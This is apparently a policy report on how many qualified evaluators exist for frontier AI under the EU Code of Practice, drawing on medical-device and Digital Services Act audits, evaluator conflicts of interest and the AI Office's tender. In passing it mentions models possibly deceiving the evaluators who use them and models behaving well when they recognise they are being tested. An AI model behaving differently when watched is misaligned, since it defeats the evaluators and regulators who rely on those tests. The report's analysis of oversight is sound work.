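Evaluators could save time by sharing tests and software. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the software behind its evaluations, adding to Inspect, its existing public toolkit. METR has published Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. A new group can therefore start with working software and concentrate on its own subject.

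Software is easier to share than tests. Once a test is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and its scores lose meaning. Evaluators cannot publish detailed biological tests without spreading dangerous knowledge. They could exchange tests privately, but then a mistake that independent methods might have exposed would affect everyone's results.

Several evaluators could also share a secure facility instead of each paying to build one. However, a facility holding so many unreleased models and confidential records would be a more valuable target, and a security failure could stop every user's work at once. Technical alternatives, such as secure enclaves, let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its confidential parts. Charnock and colleagues consider these tools promising but not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

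Automated testing could save the most labour. METR's *Progress Report* finds that AI agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. Much of the work of building and running tests is of this kind. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary, which are closer to the work of looking for hidden dangers.

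Evaluators also have to trust the agents they use. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and Ottenheimer points out that METR acknowledged it could not rule out being deceived. Using another developer's model would reduce that risk, but a developer may not want a competitor's system to read its confidential records. People would still have to check a sample of the results, so automation would reduce engineers' workload sooner than that of the senior specialists who are hardest to hire.

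For loss of control, METR thinks that periodically assessing how companies use their most capable internal models is more promising than testing each model at release. Its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. With periodic assessments, one team could cover several models at once and avoid the rush before a launch. But the Code ties outside testing to individual models, so a signatory would still have to show that a periodic review provided the evidence needed for each new release.

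## What happened when other EU laws required outside assessors

Soder and Oueslati expect that a firm legal duty would draw new evaluators into the market. Two earlier EU laws offer a rough check on this. A 2017 regulation on medical devices made certification bodies requalify under stricter rules, and their number took about seven years to recover. The Digital Services Act made the largest online platforms undergo an independent audit every year. Accounting firms took on most of the work in time for the first deadline, but researchers who read the reports found many of the audits shallow.

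### Medical devices

A notified body is a public or private organisation that a national authority has authorised to check products under EU law. Manufacturers needed a notified body's certificate for riskier medical devices long before 2017. Confidence in the system fell around 2011, when it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone that its notified body had not approved. Regulation 2017/745 required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers and made notified bodies apply for authorisation again. Because manufacturers already had to use outside assessors, the case mainly shows how raising the standard for assessors affects their number.

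A joint team of Commission and national experts examined each applicant, which then had to correct any shortcomings and wait for its national authority to decide. The process took 1,041 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), although the most recent successful applicant took 745.

Only 18 bodies held a designation under the Regulation in 2020, three years after its adoption. By 2024 there were 50, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), a yearly count by the notified bodies' association. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* found that 50 bodies still held a designation under the old medical devices directive at about that time. That number may have been higher before the EU tightened its controls in 2013.

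Only six of the 51 bodies designated under the Regulation by October 2025 had not been designated under the old rules, even though the Commission found that higher fees had raised notified bodies' revenue.

The table shows the number of notified bodies and their workload. The workload figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys the bodies for the Commission.

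| Year | Designated bodies | Applications received by autumn | Certificates issued by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 51 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The figures for applications and certificates are running totals. The gap between them is larger than the backlog because the application total includes refused applications and requests to change existing certificates.

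The bodies issued about 3,600 certificates in the year to October 2023 and about 7,000 in the year to October 2025, while the number of bodies rose only from 42 to 51. Reissued certificates probably explain part of the increase, but the Commission also found that the bodies had taken on more staff.

This growth came too late for the original deadline of 26 May 2024 for manufacturers to stop relying on old certificates. In early 2023, more than 21,000 old certificates were still valid, and about 17,000 of them were due to expire in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). By March 2023 the bodies had issued fewer than 3,000 certificates under the new rules. Team-NB (2023) wrote that it had been clear since the end of 2021 that the bodies could not recertify every device in time.

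Regulation 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones, subject to conditions. Its recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces, cite the bodies' insufficient capacity as one reason. Many manufacturers were also unprepared.

Certification is still slow. In the Austrian institute's survey of February 2026, most bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a new certificate for a manufacturer's quality management system. When the certificate also covered the product, about four in ten bodies took longer than 18 months. The Commission attributes the time almost equally to manufacturers and notified bodies. Only 14 of 52 bodies reported that more than half of their applications were complete.

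The Commission considers overall capacity comparable to what it was under the old rules, and a lack of capacity is no longer the main complaint. The bodies refused 156 applications because the device was outside the range they were authorised to certify, and cited a lack of resources for 30 refusals. Fewer bodies can certify highly complex devices, such as active implants, because these need specialised expertise.

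There is less evidence on quality. The Commission knows of no major safety crisis since the new rules began, but most devices on the market are still approved under the old ones. National authorities supervise the assessment bodies unevenly, and more manufacturers disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more consistent.

A parallel regulation on diagnostic tests, such as HIV tests, fits Soder and Oueslati's argument more closely because it brought many products under outside assessment for the first time. The number of bodies designated to assess these tests rose from 10 in early 2023 to 19 by late 2025, but all but two of the 19 had already been designated under the old rules. The EU extended the deadlines twice, and they now fall between 2027 and 2029.

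### The Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audits were due by the end of August 2024, according to EU Reporter. Detailed rules for the audits came into force only in early 2024, but all 19 services published reports by the end of that year, and the EU did not have to move the deadline.

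The market for audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) formed quickly because large firms already had the staff and a method. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In the second round, published in November 2025, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm with a commercial interest, had warned that the new market might become as concentrated as financial auditing. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that the largest firms often lack expertise in human rights.

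Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose their own auditors, and no authority has to approve them in advance. The Act requires auditors to have technical competence and proven expertise in risk management, but it sets no detailed criteria for judging either, as Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out. The Commission's later rules gave more guidance, but the platform still checks whether its auditor is capable and independent.

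*Beyond the Checkbox*, a peer-reviewed study (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), compared how auditors had checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. The auditors used a general assurance standard with techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These techniques work better for accounting controls, which usually stay the same until someone changes them, than for recommendation algorithms, which respond to each user. The researchers propose simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them.

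Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that when EY audited Facebook, it mostly copied the wording of the Digital Services Act (DSA) as its test of compliance and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY did not raise the problem. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

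The auditors tended to withhold judgement where the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired a different auditor for the next round, BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. X's motive is unknown, and the Digital Services Act allows platforms to change auditors, but the change left the second round of audits without the auditor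 that had been most critical in the first.

The audits had some value. Holznagel notes that they made public some of the platforms' internal standards, such as Facebook's rule that a user posts illegal content "frequently" only after seven infringements in a year. The published reports are vague about methods, so the auditors may have tested more than the reports show. Even so, the Digital Services Act quickly produced enough auditors to meet the deadline, but not much of the technical scrutiny its supporters wanted.

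### What carries over to frontier AI

In both cases, existing organisations supplied most of the capacity. Frontier AI has fewer to draw on, with only nine known to have tested unreleased models or agreed to do so. Large accounting and consulting firms could add staff quickly, and Deloitte has already helped Anthropic develop virology tasks. But most of these firms would lack the experience in model evaluations that the Code requires unless they worked with an existing evaluator.

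The two laws also differ in who decides whether an assessor is good enough, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. Medical device bodies needed official approval first, which took years. Platforms could appoint auditors immediately, but the quality was uneven. The Code is closer to the Digital Services Act, because signatories choose their evaluators and the AI Office can question the choice afterwards. However, the AI Office plans to score evaluators, and if a score became a condition for starting work, slow scoring could itself cause a shortage. Provisionally approving groups with a good record, then checking them more closely, would reduce that risk.

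AI developers could change evaluators, as X changed its auditor. A developer could replace a critical evaluator with a more cautious one and still comply with the Code, provided the new one was qualified and independent. The AI Office could ask signatories to explain such changes.

**Number of companies.** Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), while the Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk. Frontier AI should therefore never face a backlog of thousands of applications. If the earlier estimate of 12 teams of six is about right, a few dozen more specialists could make a real difference.

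The small number of companies also makes the market less attractive to new firms. Brundage and colleagues are encouraged by the growth of product-testing laboratories, which shows that large enough demand can eventually produce qualified assessors. Those laboratories test tens of thousands of types of product, and a handful of large firms dominate because they can spread the cost of staff and equipment across many products. An evaluator of frontier models has few customers to spread its costs across. The platform audits show that 19 customers can be enough for firms with established business elsewhere, but not that so few could support a new specialist industry.

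A platform's service is public, so outsiders can check some of what its auditor missed. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok that used test accounts. For certain accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed them by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. Outsiders can't run a comparable check on an AI model before its release, so a weak evaluation could go unnoticed for longer.

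**Standards.** By October 2025 notified bodies had 36 harmonised standards for medical devices and more than 100 guidance documents, many of which also cover diagnostic tests. Only about 40 per cent of respondents to the Commission's consultation thought the guidance made the law clearer. Platform auditors had no settled benchmarks for systemic risk, and most checked whether the platform had followed a procedure. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that, without standards, audit results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines key terms.

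Frontier AI is closer to the platforms in this respect. The Code gives evaluators a firmer starting point by requiring tests of the model itself, including attempts to draw out its full abilities, so an evaluator could not comply by reviewing documents alone. But evaluators would still have to decide what counts as a good test for loss of control or manipulation, and they might rely on the developer's criteria, as EY relied on Meta's definitions.

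Medical device manufacturers without a certificate would have had to stop selling their devices, so the shortage of notified bodies threatened hospitals' supplies and forced legislators to act. The Digital Services Act does not excuse platforms that cannot find an auditor, so they had a strong reason to find one. The Code's failure-to-appoint exception would let signatories launch models despite a shortage of evaluators, so there would be little pressure to end the shortage unless the AI Office tracked how often signatories used the exception.

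## Whether reliance on American and British evaluators is a problem

The nine organisations known to test unreleased models, or to have agreed to do so, are based in the United States, Britain and Israel. None is based in the EU. This could cause trouble in four ways:

- **Politics:** decisions in Washington or London could delay or stop tests on which European rules rely.
- **Law:** a foreign government's institute might not count as an evaluator under the Code, or might keep its findings from the AI Office.
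- **Independence:** the evaluators might be too close to the developers, most of which are American as well.
- **Method:** a few organisations that work in similar ways might all miss the same danger.

Only the political and legal worries about relying on American and British evaluators concern nationality. A European evaluator could also be too close to developers, or use the same flawed tests as everyone else.

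### Access that depends on governments

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies."

The British institute has no legal right to see a model before release, so it could not insist. Such a request can also shorten a test without preventing it. If a developer finished a model 30 business days before launch and the American review took 15, the British testers would have 15 left, fewer than the 20 the Code describes as appropriate for most tests. The request does not seem to have ended British access, since in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

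The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has moved closer to the White House. It remains part of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the institute's independence. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A European regulator would find it hard to judge how tests under an unpublished framework compare with the Code's standard.

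Private evaluators have also been drawn into American politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington in mid-September over who could be trusted to test models. The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Some White House officials and some AI executives considered the established evaluators too close to the leading companies.

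Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

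Possible replacements included contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. A contractor could qualify most easily under the Code, but it would have to show expertise in the particular risk.

The dispute could affect Europe because a developer that has to satisfy both American and EU authorities will probably prefer to use the same evaluators for both. If American officials steered companies towards contractors, the experienced nonprofits might lose some of their access to unreleased models. The nonprofits would still be eligible, since the US government has no say in who qualifies under the Code.

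A signatory could also meet its duty if a government institute withdrew or declined, because the Code reserves no role for governments. Private groups could cover loss of control, but only Irregular would be left for cyber offence. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a signatory might find no suitable evaluator.

Pressure from the US government alone would not excuse a signatory from outside testing. A company that turned away a qualified evaluator at the White House's request could not use the failure-to-appoint exception, because it would have found one. If the US government asked developers to withhold models from all foreign evaluators, they would have to either displease it or justify themselves to the AI Office.

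### Whether a foreign government institute counts

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains no rule on an evaluator's nationality or location. Signatories must explain their choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria, none of which mentions country. The Commission's summary of the AI Office's scoring plan does not include location either.

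A foreign government institute can qualify in principle, even though no company hires it. Signatories must "ensure" that qualified evaluators conduct the tests, and Appendix 3.5 uses "appoint" only in the exception for signatories whose search for evaluators fails. So a test that an institute carried out on its own initiative should count.

The Code asks signatories to describe how input from "external actors, including governments" influences their decisions, other than through independent external evaluations. This could be read as an objection to government evaluators because it separates government input from evaluation, but it does not prevent a government from providing both.

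Some researchers would not call such an institute a third party. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre classes the UK institute as a "second party", alongside OpenAI's own network of outside testers. He reserves the third-party category for much wider access, in which any user, journalist or researcher can report flaws. The institute, by contrast, refers to evaluations by "governments or other third parties". The Code does not use these categories. If a developer's invitation made a tester a second party, almost every evaluator of unreleased models would be one.

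The quality of the test may matter more than the status of the institute. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, the institute described three tiers of testing:

1. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
2. Standard tests add manual work and take one to two weeks.
3. Elevated tests, with full attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks.

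Only the last comes near the Code's 20 business days. The institute may have changed its practice since 2024, but a signatory that relied on one of its quick tests would have to show that the test was rigorous enough.

A signatory must give the AI Office any available report from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, but the evaluators control publication. The signatory must also describe the access it gave them, or arrange for them to send that information directly to the AI Office. A company can write this into a contract with METR or Irregular, but it cannot oblige a government to send information to a foreign regulator.

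An institute might also give its findings to the developer in confidence, or only in conversation, in which case no report would be available. The developer would still have to disclose all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, which seems to include outside results it knows about.

National security law could keep those results from the AI Office as well. The Code lets signatories redact their reports where national security laws that apply to them require it. If an American institute found that a model could help with a nuclear weapon, the AI Office might learn that a test had taken place but not its result. The signatory could partly make up for this by commissioning a second test with unclassified stand-ins for the secret material, a method the Code lists.

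### Ties between evaluators and developers

When Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluation in September, he named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges also thinks that an organisation of about 35 people is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

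The most serious charge is that METR was never independent of Anthropic:

- **Social ties:** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.
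- **Free use of models:** METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars.
- **Funders:** Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, draws most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the nonprofit from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but cannot prove it.

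METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it has not been able to mitigate. Its donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute.

These rules leave some questions open. The donation rule, as METR states it, covers developers' employees but not their investors. Using free tokens for tests should raise no problem under the Code, but METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and a strict regulator could ask it to pay for those.

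The evaluators' own standard has critics too. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman thinks that it has several large gaps:

- Its question about employment leaves out recent jobs as well as pending offers. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention that he had recently worked there.
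- It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It cannot deal with evaluators who soften their findings because they hope to be invited back.
- It lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with older conflict-of-interest rules in science. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

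Disclosure would be a small burden for METR, but a four-year ban on assessing a former employer would exclude some of the people who know its systems best. A rule like the heart associations' would let a former OpenAI researcher explain OpenAI's systems to colleagues but not help decide the report's conclusions.

The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the shared donors and staff moves he traced across the field. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser of Transluce.

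METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator whose main aim was to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

The same exercise shows why the ties still matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions freely, but readers still have to rely on its judgement because they cannot check the redacted evidence.

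The hope of future access would affect a European evaluator just as much. The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against outsiders who test models already on the market, but its appendix on tests before release contains no such rule, and choosing a different evaluator next time would probably not count as retaliation anyway. Most new European groups would also be small, and Tech Policy Press notes that small organisations are especially vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. But the new groups could have different donors and fewer friends at the developers.

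### Methods that several evaluators share

A second evaluator helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, two evaluators will both miss it 4 per cent of the time, and three will all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that half of that 20 per cent comes from a flaw in a method all the evaluators use. They then all fail together 10 per cent of the time, however many there are. Two evaluators both miss the danger about 11 per cent of the time, and three all miss it about 10 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how little an extra evaluator adds when it repeats the others' tests.

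The leading evaluators share tools and methods. The British and American institutes had begun to set up joint testing by 2024, and other evaluators can use the British institute's Inspect toolkit. Nobody has measured how far their errors overlap, but some weaknesses affect several of them. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave well for every evaluator that relies on watching its behaviour. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary between prompts. His firm sells evaluations, so he has a reason to find fault with existing ones.

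Where evaluators are based could matter most when they test for harmful manipulation. The UK institute's large study of political persuasion recruited people in Britain, and its results might not hold for voters in Poland or Portugal, who would use the models in other languages and argue about different issues. Longpre argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that finding flaws often requires people with varied expertise from around the world. European testers would bring some of that variety.

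For the other risks, evaluators with different methods would help more than evaluators in different countries. A team in Paris that ran the standard tests with Inspect would add capacity but would miss most of the same problems as existing evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to let embedded evaluators publish where their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company's. These disagreements would give the AI Office a rough idea of how much evaluators' methods differ.

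Too much variety in tests makes their results hard to compare. Common methods are most useful where people already know how to measure a risk, as they do for parts of cyber offence. Cotra sees no settled methods for loss of control, so agreeing early on one approach there could lead every evaluator to make the same mistake.

### The case for using foreign evaluators

Specialists in testing frontier models tend to work near the companies that build them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The job moves that worry Bak-Coleman are also one way evaluators learn how developers work.

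A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that although most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside AI companies, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and leading cybersecurity and audit firms already have much of what outside evaluation needs. It argues that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards outside evaluation. The EU's rules could supply part of that system for evaluators in any country.

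A rule that evaluators must be European would immediately worsen the shortage. None of the nine organisations would qualify, so signatories could use the failure-to-appoint exception for every risk until European groups had established a track record. Meanwhile, developers are considering evaluators outside the nine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

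The AI Office already buys expertise from METR, an American evaluator. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to support the AI Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. Europe gains some of METR's knowledge without building a rival, but the contract is awkward because the AI Office also plans to score evaluators. METR remains eligible because this money does not come from a developer, but competitors could reasonably ask whether the AI Office would judge its own contractor as strictly as it judged them.

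Governments share methods as well. In 2024 the EU became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test AI. The Code mentions the network as a possible source of information on new risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), covers how to define the aims of an evaluation and choose suitable tests.

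Published guidance of this kind would stay available to Europe even if the United States left the network or its institute changed direction. But membership does not entitle the AI Office to another government's confidential findings or let it require a foreign institute to test a particular model before its release in Europe.

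## Evaluators based in Europe and the AI Office's own capacity

The AI Office cannot require a foreign institute to test a model, so Europe's own expertise matters. The AI Office set aside about €9 million for outside help with testing, and American organisations won some of the most specialised work. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. In 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for 100. A few European companies and public bodies test models or study how to test them.

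The AI Office's officials and contractors test models for the regulator. They add to Europe's expertise, but a signatory still needs its own independent evaluator.

### The €9 million tender

The AI Office opened the bidding in July 2025, with a deadline of 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, which announced the tender in advance, gave the total as €9,080,000.

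The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five of them each cover one type of risk and ask for similar services:

- workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and where to set thresholds;
- new tests that stay private to the Commission;
- adaptation of existing public tests to the AI Office's framework;
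- a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk;
- complex evaluations on request, such as uplift studies;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. The lot values in the table come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged AI safety groups to bid. The figure for the first two lots is the total minus the other four.

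| Lot | Value | Contractors known to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €3.8 million together with lot 2 | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | See lot 1 | Not known |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
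| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark |
| 6. Interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

METR's contract to support the AI Office's work on loss of control may be part of lot 3, but METR's description of its income is not enough to confirm this.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project with the AI Office under Lot 1. The consortium will produce risk models and benchmarks, assess frontier models, and stress-test them to see how far they could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI is experienced in attacking models' safeguards, SecureBio in biological threats, and SaferAI in governance and risk modelling. Among the subcontractors, GovAI contributes threat modelling and EquiStamp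 builds the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggested such consortia for organisations that lack the full range of expertise on their own.

SecureBio will fit existing tests into the Commission's framework, including its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the AI Office will draw on some of the same expertise as the US government.

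Two of the three main partners, FAR.AI and SecureBio, are American, and they are the ones with track records of testing unreleased models. SaferAI is based in Paris, and GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is British. In this lot, the EU is mostly buying foreign expertise, although its officials will learn from the work and keep the tests.

The lot could also help with chemical, radiological and nuclear risk. None of the nine organisations known to test unreleased models is a private specialist in these risks available to signatories. FAR.AI lists Nemesys Insights as the partner with expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A signatory that needs an evaluator would have reason to approach Nemesys Insights, probably together with a group that has more experience of testing models.

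The team for Lot 5, the sociotechnical contract, is much more European. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, as a partner, along with Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark. Academics from Leiden and Oxford will advise. Technopolis, a policy consultancy, previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its team will develop tests and a technical toolkit for checking compliance, and carry out evaluations when the AI Office asks. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

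Lot 5, on sociotechnical risks, adds the least to the supply of evaluators that signatories must find. These risks fall outside the Code's four specified risks, so a signatory has to analyse them only if it identifies them as systemic. A European team with experience in discrimination or threats to free speech would be useful to the AI Office but could not test a model for cyber offence.

The sums are small for this kind of work. If every lot lasts three years, the tender provides about €3 million a year. At the $400,000 a year that METR pays some senior specialists, that would employ about nine people, with nothing left for computing or materials. The loss-of-control lot alone would pay for fewer than two. Organisations with lower salaries can employ more people, and building a test once for the AI Office costs less than testing every new model. But the tender could still fund far fewer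 than the 72 specialists in the earlier estimate of what the Code requires.

Keeping tests private prevents developers from training their models on them, but it also prevents other evaluators from learning from them, and a contractor presumably cannot reuse them when a provider hires it. The AI Office could share the methods behind the tests, or the parts that models have already made obsolete, without revealing the questions in current use.

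### European companies and public bodies

SaferAI is the only member of the lot 1 consortium known to be based in the EU. Much of its work concerns how developers manage risk, and it has published ratings of their practices. That expertise would help an evaluator decide what to measure and judge how dangerous a given result is. SaferAI would probably still need partners like those it has in the consortium to test a model for dangers such as biological risk.

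Several European companies specialise in testing AI models:

- **Giskard**, in Paris, publishes Phare, a benchmark that checks models for false statements, bias and harmful content in several languages.
- **PRISM Eval**, also in Paris, uses automated attacks to find out how easily a model's safeguards give way. It ran them on 41 models for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.
- **LatticeFlow**, in Zurich and so outside the EU, worked with ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT on COMPL-AI, which turns the AI Act's requirements into benchmarks.

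These published results come from models that were already available. They would not include confidential work for developers, so they are an incomplete guide to what the companies have done. The Code does not require experience with unreleased models. A lack of expertise in the risk may be a bigger obstacle, since false statements and bias are not closely related to the Code's four risks.

PRISM Eval's speciality is closest to what the Code requires, and it takes skills similar to those FAR.AI used to attack GPT-5's safeguards. A European company that is good at such attacks could qualify for the same kind of work if it had a partner who knows which answers about pathogens are dangerous.

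Some of those partners exist in Europe. TNO, for example, runs laboratories for defence against chemical and biological weapons and takes part in the sociotechnical lot. Its scientists have the knowledge that most evaluators lack, but they would need experience in drawing out a model's full abilities. The Commission could fund such partnerships more cheaply than a new organisation, because each partner already has staff and facilities.

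France's national institute, INESIA, which Soder and Oueslati cited as a model for governments, dates from early 2025. It coordinates four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Together they have security engineers, AI researchers and people who know how to check whether a test measures what it should. INESIA could start quickly because it uses existing bodies, but it adds fewer new specialists than an institute with a large recruitment budget, such as the British one.

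A signatory could benefit from INESIA's tests as it could from the British institute's, but could not hire INESIA at will. American or British law would be less likely to stop an institute in an EU country from sending its findings to the AI Office, although French secrecy rules could still apply to INESIA's classified work.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, works with the AI Office on testing methods. The EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. With that access, ENISA could study what such a model can do to European networks, but it would be an evaluator under the Code only if it tested the model for cyber offence to the Code's standard.

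### The Network of Evaluators and the scientific panel

The AI Office has set up two groups of outside experts, neither of which is a testing organisation. One of them, the Network of Evaluators, brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies to improve the science of evaluating general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. It grew out of the AI Office's December 2024 workshop for evaluators.

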